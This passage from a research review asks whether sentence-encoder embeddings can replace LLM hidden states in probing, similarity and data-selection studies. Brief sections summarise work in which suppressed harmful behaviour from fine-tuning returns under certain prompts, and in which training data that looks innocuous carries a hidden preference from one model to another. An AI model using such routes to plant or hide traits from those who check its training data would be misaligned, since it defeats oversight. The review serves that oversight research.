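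The result also needs to be compared with a realistic upper limit. When Peng and colleagues trained two SAEs on different texts embedded by the same model, only 26% to 59% of the directions matched. So if 40% of an encoder's features matched features in an LLM, the two models might share most of their features or fairly few. Researchers could estimate the upper limit by training both SAEs on the same texts and comparing two SAEs of the same LLM in the same way.

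## Using the encoder as a baseline for probes

A probe on Llama's hidden states that predicts which questions Llama will get wrong may be detecting that Llama has failed to recall the answer. But it may only have learned that Llama usually gets questions about minor athletes wrong, which can be learned without hidden states. A sentence encoder can help separate these explanations because it computes its vectors without access to Llama. If a second probe, trained on the encoder's vectors, predicts Llama's mistakes equally well, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything specific to Llama. If the first probe predicts them better, only that improvement might reflect information specific to Llama.

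This baseline can be hard to beat, as Sharma and colleagues' results for GPT-4o showed. An encoder probe learns something about the LLM from the LLM's past answers, for example that the LLM does better at geography than at sport. But the probe's success doesn't show what the LLM's hidden states contain.

### Scoring the predictions

Most studies of this kind report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one question at random that the LLM answered correctly and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the correctly answered question the higher score, with ties counting as half:

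$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the $n_+$ questions the LLM got right, $j$ runs over the $n_-$ it got wrong, and $s$ is the probe's score. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold. Always guessing the more common outcome gives 0.5, even if that guess is right most of the time.

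A predictor can reach a high AUROC without using anything about a question except its subject. Suppose half the questions in a test concern science, where an LLM is right 90% of the time, and half concern history, where it is right 10% of the time. AUROC compares pairs made up of one question the LLM got right and one it got wrong. A predictor that checks only the subject orders a pair correctly when the right answer was in science and the wrong one in history, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. In another 18%, both questions come from the same subject and tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

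### Question-side and model-side information

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) call such cues question-side information, which includes anything that different models could extract from a question, such as its subject or format. Model-side information is specific to one LLM, such as whether it has learned the fact needed to answer the question. They argue that many reported successes at predicting an LLM's errors from its hidden states rely heavily on question-side information.

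Some of these cues come from flaws in the test. In one dataset, the only correct answer listed for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A probe can then learn that answers to questions about fields of work are often marked wrong, whatever the LLM has learned about Bernoulli. Question format is another cue. On the Mintaka dataset, LLaMA-3-8B answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly, but only 40% of those with a numerical answer.

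To measure the combined effect of such cues, Seo and colleagues propose the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), which takes four steps:

1. The LLM answers every question, and the researchers record whether each answer is correct.
2. They train a small neural network to predict this from the LLM's hidden state at the point where the answer begins. A validation set determines which layer to use.
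3. They train a second network of the same design on SBERT vectors of the questions. Its score is the AQE.
4. They subtract the AQE from the first network's score to estimate the contribution of model-side information.

The clearest results come from ParaRel, a set of about 25,000 questions in 31 domains. In one version of the test, the training and test questions came from the same 15 domains, while in the other, the test questions came from the remaining 16. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100 for LLaMA-3-8B.

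| Domains in training and test | SBERT | Hidden states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 82.61 | 88.76 | 6.15 |
| Different | 57.55 | 70.34 | 12.79 |

With the same domains, the encoder achieved 84% of the hidden-state probe's improvement over chance. Reporting only the 88.76 would have greatly overstated the evidence that LLaMA's hidden states show what it can answer. With different domains, the encoder's share fell to 37%. The hidden-state probe also lost 18 points, so it too had relied on the domains.

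Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more model-side information when question-side cues are weaker. The larger LLaMA-3-70B fits this pattern, and its gap grows from 3.90 to 15.37 (the paper prints the first gap as 2.90, but the scores it reports give 3.90). Some of the figures for Mintaka and another dataset, HotpotQA, are also inconsistent with one another.

The opposite happened on Explain, a dataset of requests such as "Please give me an explanation about 'Winston Churchill'." The gap for LLaMA-3-8B shrank from 15.28 to 6.66 when the domains differed. So removing shortcuts does not always increase the hidden states' advantage. Some of their advantage over the encoder on familiar domains may not carry over to new ones.

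In *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), a larger encoder also lost its advantage on new kinds of question. The study used the hidden states of six open LLMs at the end of each question to predict whether they would answer correctly. Its probe takes the average hidden state for correctly answered questions, subtracts the average for the others, and scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. The baselines were logistic regression and boosted decision trees on vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and the LLM's own stated confidence.

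Logistic regression on the encoder's vectors did slightly better than the hidden states on trivia questions like those in training. The hidden states beat the best baseline on other questions, by 10 to 22 AUROC points for the birth years of notable people, 5 to 18 for the countries of cities and 4 to 15 for Olympic medals. No method worked well on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal that the meaning of the question does not provide. But logistic regression and boosted trees can fit the quirks of a training set much more closely than a difference between two averages. This would help them on trivia and hurt them elsewhere, which matches the results. Using the difference of averages on both the hidden states and the encoder embeddings would show how much of the advantage came from the hidden states.

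### Can one score be subtracted from the other?

AQE assumes that the question-side and model-side contributions add up to the hidden-state probe's score. This can't be literally true of AUROC, because two useless signals would score 0.5 each and add up to a perfect 1. Counting only the improvement over 0.5 doesn't solve the problem, because two independent signals that each scored 0.90 would combine to 1.30, which is above the maximum.

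A simple statistical model gives a more realistic rule. Suppose the two signals are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for questions the LLM gets right and wrong. If $z$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability equal to the AUROC, the best combination of the signals satisfies

$$z_{\text{both}}^2=z_{\text{question}}^2+z_{\text{model}}^2$$

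For the ParaRel scores, this implies that the model-side signal alone would have an AUROC of about 0.78 when the domains are the same and 0.69 when they differ, so it would be weaker when the domains differ even though the gap doubled. Real signals may not follow this model, but it shows that a wider gap is not enough to conclude that a probe uses more model-side information.

Another assumption is that SBERT holds too little knowledge to affect the result. The version Seo and colleagues used has only 22.7 million parameters, and they treat its knowledge as independent of LLaMA's. But even a small encoder may give famous names recognisably different vectors from obscure ones, and LLaMA has probably learned more about famous people. AQE would then count part of LLaMA's knowledge as question-side information, making the gap too small. This problem is probably worse with a larger encoder, especially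 one converted from LLaMA itself.

Using a small encoder can cause the opposite error, because it may miss features of the question that any good LLM would extract. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for text baselines that included the encoder E5. Which capabilities a request calls for is a property of the request, so the probes' higher accuracy is not evidence of anything specific to Llama.

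Finally, AQE assumes that both probes extract the available information equally well. Giving them the same design doesn't guarantee this, because the vectors differ in length and the hidden states can be taken from different layers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tuned the penalty on large weights in their probes instead of leaving it at the default. Across four LLMs, this raised AUROC from 0.786–0.851 to 0.886–0.900. For some of the LLMs, the gain was larger than the 6.15-point ParaRel gap.

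The type of probe can matter just as much. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network reached 0.76. Hidden states can't hold a negative amount of information about the model, but a poor probe can still produce a negative gap, as in Sharma and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Adding hidden states to the baseline

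A researcher can avoid the assumption that contributions add by fitting one predictor with the hidden states and one without them, then comparing the two on the same test questions:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}(\text{baseline and hidden states})-\mathrm{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

This measures how much the hidden states improve a prediction that already uses the baseline. The result still depends on how well the probes are fitted, because a long vector of hidden states can make the combined predictor overfit.

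*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) recommends a fitted, paired comparison as the default. Its probes predict how sensitive an LLM is to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. Adding hidden states to a combination of other predictors raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but with only 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137, which includes zero. The combination was also not the strongest baseline available, since one of those predictors, based on the LLM's uncertainty about its answer, reached 0.727 when fitted alone.

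That result also shows that model-specific information need not come from hidden states. On ParaRel with different domains, Seo and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B for a one-word answer and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This average reached an AUROC of 73.12, compared with 70.34 for the hidden-state probe. It is worth including as a baseline, especially for closed models that provide token probabilities.

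### Matching the text

An encoder is a fair control only if it gets the same text as the LLM. *Why2Speak* (2026) predicted whether a model would decide to intervene, using either the model's hidden states or TF-IDF (word frequencies weighted towards rare words). The hidden states did only modestly better before the model had reasoned about the decision, but much better afterwards. The paper takes this as evidence that the model develops more information about its decision while reasoning. However, the TF-IDF predictor had only the input text. The reasoning may state the decision almost outright, so a fair comparison would give the predictor the reasoning too.

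In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared probes with an encoder baseline on exactly the same text. They asked whether an LLM's hidden states contain information about events in a story before it writes them. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories in response to the prompt "Write a long story". Another LLM then marked 23,355 events and gave each one or more labels for change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story.

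At the end of each event, the researchers recorded the LLM's hidden state and trained linear probes on it to predict the labels of later events. They trained the same kind of probe on embeddings of exactly the text the LLM had written up to that point, which they computed with Google's gemini-embedding-2. One version embedded the whole text at once, and another split it into chunks at the ends of events and averaged the chunks' embeddings. Each story belonged entirely to the training, validation or test set.

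The metric was average precision. For each true case, this takes the share of true cases among all the test cases the probe ranked at least that high, then averages those shares. A constant guess scores the overall share of true cases rather than 0.5. The table gives the average over the three labels for the next event.

| Source of the prediction | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
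| Hidden states | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |
| Embedding of the whole text | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| Average of chunk embeddings | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| Embedding of the last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| TF-IDF | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.528 |
| Length of the story so far | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
| Constant guess | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |

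The hidden states beat the better of the two main text predictors by 0.041 to 0.090, a statistically significant difference in all four models. In three of the models, embeddings of just the last three sentences did better than both main predictors, which reduces the hidden states' advantage somewhat. The best text predictor for each model achieved 65% to 84% of the hidden states' improvement over a constant guess. Even the length of the story so far had some predictive value.

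For events further ahead, the hidden states beat a constant guess up to at least the fourth event, but they no longer had a significant advantage over both main text predictors. Without the embeddings for comparison, one might have concluded that the LLMs have information about their stories, several events in advance, that a reader of the text would lack. For the fifth event ahead in Mistral's stories, the averaged chunk embeddings were significantly better than the hidden states. The averaged embeddings give every part of the story equal weight, while a single hidden state may mostly reflect what comes next.

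Jung and colleagues caution that the advantage at the next event "does not establish that the observed text lacks equivalent predictive information". An LLM computes its hidden states from the prompt and the text written so far, and the prompt was always the same, so the text could hardly lack that information. The advantage therefore shows only that a linear probe can extract the information more easily from the hidden states than from the encoder's embeddings.

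The size of that advantage depends on how strong the text predictor is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied LLMs that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. It used the first 48 tokens of each response to predict whether the answer would be correct, in cases where the model had not yet given one. Predictions from hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for TF-IDF on the same text, but they did not clearly beat those of a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the visible text.

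The study also found a signal when it compared two answers to the same question. Information in the question cannot explain this signal, because any score computed from the question alone is the same for both answers. Differences in the wording of the answers could still explain it.

Even when a probe predicts clearly better from hidden states than from text, that doesn't show that the model uses the information. Jung and colleagues used a direction from their probe to try to steer new stories towards or away from events involving relationships between characters. In OLMo, steering towards these events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. In a smaller trial, the method failed to control Gemma's stories, although Gemma's hidden states had given the most accurate predictions.

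### Another language model as the baseline

Suppose Qwen's hidden states predict the next event in Qwen's own story better than an encoder's embeddings do. The hidden states may reflect something particular to Qwen, or the hidden states of any LLM that processed the story might predict the event equally well. An encoder baseline can't separate these explanations, but a second LLM can because it shares Qwen's training objective and much of its general knowledge.

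In a related comparison, *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B to predict which MMLU questions each of them would answer correctly, without showing them the answers. The two models predicted Qwen's results about equally well, and they also predicted Llama's about equally well. The paper concludes that LLMs have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But it tested what the fine-tuned models could report, and a probe might recover information from their hidden states that doesn't appear in their output.

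*Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides a hidden state into a public part, which reflects features of the question that any model could extract, and a private part, such as whether the model's recall succeeded. It then uses a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether another model will answer correctly. If a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than those of an equally capable model, that would be evidence of private information.

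Another model's hidden states work very well for some properties. Rathmayr and colleagues tried to detect unsupported claims in responses that an LLM had written from retrieved documents. They gave a separate LLM, the observer, the documents, the question and the finished response. They then averaged the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response and trained a logistic regression on 15,090 human-labeled examples.

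With four observers, AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test responses from six LLMs. Prompting the observers to judge whether a response contained unsupported claims gave only 0.418 to 0.728, though this used a single untuned prompt. Leaving one of the six LLMs out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02.

Rathmayr and colleagues also checked simpler explanations. Response length alone reached an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the best observer's AUROC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. A text encoder fine-tuned to mark unsupported passages reached 0.864. Pooling responses from different LLMs also made the task easier, because some LLMs hallucinate far more often than others. When they scored each LLM separately, the best observer averaged 0.857.

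A probe can therefore detect this kind of hallucination from the hidden states of a model that didn't write the response. This makes sense because whether the documents support a claim depends only on what the documents and the claim say. A probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the response might succeed for the same reason, so its success alone would not show that the model represents its own errors in a special way. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test such a probe, so their study can't show how much those hidden states would add.

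### Agreement between sampled answers

Researchers can also use an encoder to measure an LLM's uncertainty. They ask the LLM the same question several times, embed the answers and average the cosine similarities between the embeddings. If the answers disagree, the LLM is probably unsure. This measure depends on the LLM because the encoder embeds the LLM's own answers.

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) compared this method with probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on four datasets, while agreement between sentence embeddings never exceeded 0.541. The two methods had different information, so this gap is not decisive evidence in favor of hidden states.

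The datasets supplied true and false answers, and the probes used the models' hidden states from the end of each answer. The agreement measure used five new answers that the LLM generated from the prompt alone, so its score didn't depend on the answer being tested. If every prompt appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, a score based only on the prompt has the same distribution for true and false answers. Its expected AUROC is therefore 0.5, however well it measures uncertainty. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and says that the results don't reflect an inherent weakness of sampling.

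The probes' scores are also hard to interpret without a text-only baseline. One dataset has 200 true statements but draws on only 78 facts, and the paper describes splitting the data by label rather than by fact. The same facts could therefore appear in both the training and test sets, which may help explain the near-perfect scores on that dataset. In another dataset, HaluEval, GPT-style models wrote the false answers, so a probe might detect their style or length. A suitable control would train the same probe on a sentence encoder's embeddings of each prompt together with its supplied answer.

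## Wrong conclusions from encoder similarity and the tests that expose them

An encoder computes its vector from the text and nothing else. Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama until it refuses every question about museums. The encoder's vector for "The museum closes at five on Sundays" is exactly the same afterwards, although Llama's hidden states for the sentence may have changed a lot. If $f(x_i)$ is the encoder's vector for text $i$, the similarity between texts $i$ and $j$ is

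$$s_{ij}=\cos\big(f(x_i),f(x_j)\big)$$

and no LLM appears in the formula. A researcher who used $s_{ij}$ to measure the effect of the fine-tuning would find no change, whatever had happened to Llama.

Fine-tuning Llama can change the correlation between its similarities and the encoder's. The encoder stays the same, so the change comes entirely from Llama, and measuring it requires Llama's hidden states. Even an encoder that matched the original model perfectly would match the fine-tuned one only to the extent that fine-tuning preserved the similarities.

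The same argument applies to two different LLMs. If one places the museum sentence closer to its paraphrase and the other places it closer to a sentence about a bakery, the encoder's ranking can match only one of them. So if two LLMs differ on 20% of such comparisons, any encoder's error rate, averaged over the two, is at least 10%.

### Prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared an encoder with hidden states on fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning an LLM on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removing it after training. It largely works. Without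 a system prompt, the inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers only 1.2% of the time, but restoring the training instruction raised the rate to 48.1%, and some other prompts also raised it.

Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back. They took the cosine between the model's hidden state just before its response and the average hidden state of the training examples. For comparison, they took the cosine between the encoder BGE's vectors for the test prompt and the training instruction. They repeated the experiment with a harmless habit, writing in capital letters. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each cosine and how often a prompt brought the behaviour back.

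| Behaviour and model | Hidden states | BGE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The harmful-answers experiment covered ten fine-tuned models, five of each size, and BGE gave each test prompt the same score for all ten. The correlations for capital letters were probably negative because some test prompts told the model not to capitalise. An encoder is likely to place those prompts close to "You always capitalize your responses", since cosine similarity captures negation poorly.

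The comparison isn't entirely even, because the hidden states covered a prompt together with a question, while BGE embedded only the prompt. Kwon and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest correlation, which would inflate the hidden states' score if they chose it using the same prompts they scored it on, though one of their captions suggests they used separate ones. A useful extra control would be to test hidden states from Qwen before fine-tuning. If those predicted the behaviour as well as the fine-tuned model's hidden states did, BGE's lower scores would reflect how it represents prompts in general, rather than its lack of information about the fine-tuning.

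### Training data with the same meaning and different effects

Using an encoder to check the content of training data can also miss that the data could teach a model something unwanted, as subliminal learning shows. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A "teacher" model with a system prompt about loving owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student", which started as the same model, trained on those numbers and then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

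Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences unrelated to animals, once with a system prompt about loving an animal and once without. An LLM judge discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed mentions of the animal. When the prompt was about dolphins, student models trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on the neutral ones. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Even paraphrases of sentences insulting dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points.

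Two datasets with nearly the same meaning therefore had clearly different effects. An encoder that worked as intended would place each paraphrase close to its counterpart, which could lead a researcher to treat the datasets as interchangeable. Gisler and colleagues checked meaning with LLM judges, not an encoder, so encoder vectors might still contain some trace of the teacher's preference. Training a classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart, then testing it on paraphrases of new sentences, would show whether they do.

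The effect also seems to depend on the student's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student before repeating the number experiment. With the noise, the change in preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama-3.1-8B. If the numbers had carried the preference through meaningful associations, such as nines for a cat's nine lives, noise should have weakened the effect. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that accidental features of the weights, shared by teacher and student, play a key role. If so, the same dataset, with the same encoder vectors, can affect one model and leave another unchanged.

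The appropriate check is to run the same texts through the model before and after training and subtract the hidden states. Hadley and Gultepe did this on 512 number sequences that contained no hidden preference. When they created the teacher's preference by adding a vector to its hidden states at one layer, the student's hidden states shifted in nearly the same direction at that layer. When they created it with a system prompt, they found no such match at any layer, although the student's preference changed about as much or more. So comparing hidden states can reveal a change that an encoder can't, but searching for one expected direction may still miss the change.

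It is still unclear how common subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the weights. The effect was weak when those matrices were very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new kinds of training task tested.

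One alternative to inspecting content is to trace a behaviour to training examples through the model's gradients, which show how each example would change the weights. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested three such methods on three models. The methods identified the responsible data in some settings but not reliably.

### Prompts that mean nearly the same

Nief and colleagues also found that a small change to the prompt can switch the learned preference on or off. At one LoRA setting, students trained with the system prompt "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. You are a helpful assistant." mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under an otherwise identical prompt that named Qwen and Alibaba Cloud. Students trained without a system prompt mentioned wolves in 16% to 19% of answers under the ChatGPT prompt, so the wording alone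 explains only a small part of the gap. An encoder may well separate the two prompts because the names differ, but the distance between their vectors was the same before the students were trained, when neither prompt triggered the preference.

Rewording a prompt can also change the output of a model without special training. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five wordings of the same counting instruction. The correct answer was 10. Two wordings produced 10, two produced 8, and the original produced 14. The study also decoded the most likely digit from the residual stream just before layer 26. It was 10 for both the original wording and one of the wordings that produced the correct answer. Even when two prompts agreed at one layer inside the LLM, at least as measured by this decoding, their outputs could differ.

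In *When Stability Fails* (2026), LLMs ranked 20 genes from identical data under two similar prompts. The overlap between the two lists ranged from almost complete to minimal, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence because one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other effect size, and a careful analyst might also rank the genes differently under those instructions. The error in the encoder's similarity score would then be a failure to distinguish two different tasks.

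*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) uses the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to find three similar prompts for each story prompt, but notes that similar meaning doesn't establish that two prompts set the same task. It then repeats the matching with TF-IDF. If the result holds with both methods, it is less likely to depend on the encoder. The repetition can't show that the matched prompts are equivalent for the LLM, since both methods use only the prompts' text.

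Rewording a prompt doesn't always change its effect on a model's hidden states. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) measured how hidden states changed when a prompt asked about a different attribute of the same input, such as the emotion in a story. Across most layers, the change was largely the same for three rewordings of the question. But *TokDrift* (2025) changed the spacing in computer code, which doesn't affect the code's meaning, and found that for some rewriting rules the hidden states before and after were not very similar, even in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. An encoder therefore has to be tested on the specific rewordings it will be used for.

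### Embedding what the model writes

The argument from text alone does not apply when the encoder embeds an LLM's outputs, because fine-tuning that changes Llama's answers can also change their embeddings. These embeddings measure behaviour, so two models that reach the same answers by different internal routes will look alike.

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) uses embeddings this way to detect copied system prompts. The type of prompt (original, copy or unrelated) explained 24.4% of the variation in output similarity on average. The share was 42.9% on GSM8K, where answers contain worked solutions, but only 1.7% on MMLU, where different prompts mostly lead to the same short answers. A near-zero difference on MMLU would therefore be poor evidence that two prompts leave the model in the same internal state.

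Similarity between outputs needs a reference point. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) embedded 24,480 research hypotheses from 12 models. For hypotheses about the same materials-science paper, the average cosine was 0.64 between models from different companies and 0.72 between two samples from the same model. Hypotheses from different models were therefore almost as similar as repeated samples from one model. Without the 0.72 baseline, 0.64 could be mistaken for moderate agreement.

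Researchers can also check embeddings against another judgement of the same outputs. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) used an LLM judge to label whether pairs of maths solutions took the same approach. The judge labelled 77.2% of the pairs with high cosine similarity as the same and 90.6% of those with low similarity as different. The paper concludes that the encoder rarely scores different solutions as similar, but nearly a quarter of the high-similarity pairs used different approaches. The figures suggest that the encoder's low scores are more reliable than its high ones. The test also left out the middle third of the similarity range, where mistakes are probably most common.

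A change in text length can look like a change in content. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022. That study averaged token vectors from DeBERTa, a model without contrastive training, and measured similarity as the mean cosine between comments.

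Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The mean cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, about eight times the reported change. It also rose with length for BGE, a contrastively trained encoder, from 0.452 to 0.612, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 for another encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2.

They then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any link to topic, author, date or political side. The random replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they instead sorted the comments into five bands by length and compared only comments in the same band, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of the three models.

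Centering did not solve the problem. After centering, DeBERTa's similarities were high for very short and very long comments and low for those in between. Liu and Shu show on another dataset that centering vectors and then rescaling them to length 1 can reverse a real effect.

### Selecting training data

Some applications need text representations that are useful for one particular LLM. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared ways to choose 10,000 training examples for Llama 2 7B. They had a few dozen to a few hundred examples of each target task and looked for training examples with a high cosine similarity to them. One method, RDS+, represented each text by a position-weighted average of the last-layer hidden states of the model to be trained. Others used the encoders GTR and NV-Embed. The table shows average scores on seven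 tasks after training, and its last column leaves out AlpacaEval, a test of general chat.

| Selection method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million | From 5.8 million, without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's hidden states (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 | 46.7 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 43.2 |

NV-Embed led a major benchmark for encoders at the time, yet with the larger pool it barely beat random selection on average. Almost all of its gap to GTR comes from AlpacaEval, where it scored 10.9 and GTR scored 43.8. On the other six tasks, the two encoders are about equal and both clearly beat random selection, though the hidden states still lead them by about three points. Each score except the random baseline comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

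The results support using hidden states to select training data, but they don't show that Llama 2's own hidden states are special. To test that, a researcher would select data with another LLM's hidden states, train Llama 2 on it and compare the results. RDS+ is also a tuned version of its method, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) improved on it by 0.7 to 1.5 points by first reducing the number of dimensions in the hidden states.

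Yang and colleagues, who also preferred hidden states to an encoder, report an average gain of 3 to 4 points over a random order of training problems. That comparison does not show whether an encoder would have produced a worse order.

### Encoder vectors under another name

When a study groups embedding models with LLMs, as Mahajan and colleagues did with ada-002, readers may mistake a finding about encoders for one about LLMs' hidden states. The risk is greater outside AI research, where "language model" can mean either kind of model.

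Neuroscientists embed captions of photographs and use the vectors to predict brain activity in people viewing the photographs. *Visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (2022) is one such study, but readers can't tell from the title whether the vectors came from a generative LLM's hidden states or from a sentence encoder. If they came from an encoder, the finding would show that caption meaning, as the encoder represents it, predicts brain activity. Extending the finding to the hidden states of Llama or GPT-4o would require a separate comparison. The first things to check in such a study are therefore the exact model, layer and pooling method.

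Even when a study uses the right model, that model may not be responsible for the result. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that caption embeddings predict activity in brain areas selective for places, bodies and faces, in most cases only slightly worse than features from vision models. It attributes much of the embeddings' success to the meanings of the words in the caption. Simple word vectors might do nearly as well, so they are a sensible baseline to test before crediting an LLM.

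### Similar representations, different answers

Even if an encoder passes every check and its similarity structure closely matches Llama's, the two may not process texts in the same way. This is true even of two LLMs. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared LLMs from eight families on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness. They recorded hidden states at the last token of each problem and divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Linear CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

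Usama and Chang also found more agreement on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Pairs of models had a CKA of 0.951 on problems where their answers differed and 0.906 where their answers matched. They conclude that LLMs share a way of encoding inputs but not a way of reasoning about them.

The figures give weaker support for the first part of this conclusion than they appear to. With 201 hard problems and 3,000-dimensional vectors, noise that varied equally in all directions would produce a linear CKA of about 0.94, so a raw score of 0.897 is hard to interpret without null calibration.

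The difference in agreement between hard and easy problems also varies by subject. Agreement was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 in truthfulness and 0.007 in common sense, but lower by 0.122 in maths. These four gaps average only 0.02, compared with 0.067 when Usama and Chang pooled the problems. Much of the pooled gap may therefore be due to the hard and easy groups having different mixes of subjects.

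The drop to 0.274 is more striking, but it is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.917 that the paper also gives for "deep layers". All the hidden states come from before the model starts its answer, so the drop does not directly measure a difference in reasoning.

Their most useful result for anyone testing an encoder is a baseline from LLMs with random weights, which had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained LLMs. The high chance level of CKA could explain part of this, but nearest neighbours showed the same pattern. Untrained models shared 59% of each problem's five nearest neighbours and trained models shared 44%, while chance is below 1%. So two networks can agree far more than shuffled data would, even if neither has learned anything.

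Usama and Chang also tested whether shared information affected the answers. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66% of the time on another model, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. But the information that predicts whether an answer will be correct may not be the information that produces it, so other shared information could still affect the answers.

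Similarity between representations can still predict behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 LLMs in 276 pairs on cooperative games and creative writing. In a word-guessing game, the predicted number of correct guesses was 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. More similar pairs also wrote less novel texts. Both effects remained after controls for model size and differences in ability.

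The relationship was strongest for early layers, which suggests that shared vocabulary may explain much of it. The pairs also include each model matched with itself, so the analysis would be worth repeating without those 23 self-pairs. An encoder couldn't have produced this result from a fixed set of texts.

### An order for the tests

The cases above suggest an order for testing whether encoder embeddings can replace an LLM's hidden states. The early tests take little effort, and if the embeddings fail one, the later tests are unnecessary.

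| Test | Reason to stop |
|---|---|
| Write down the claim and the model it concerns | It is about how models differ on the same texts |
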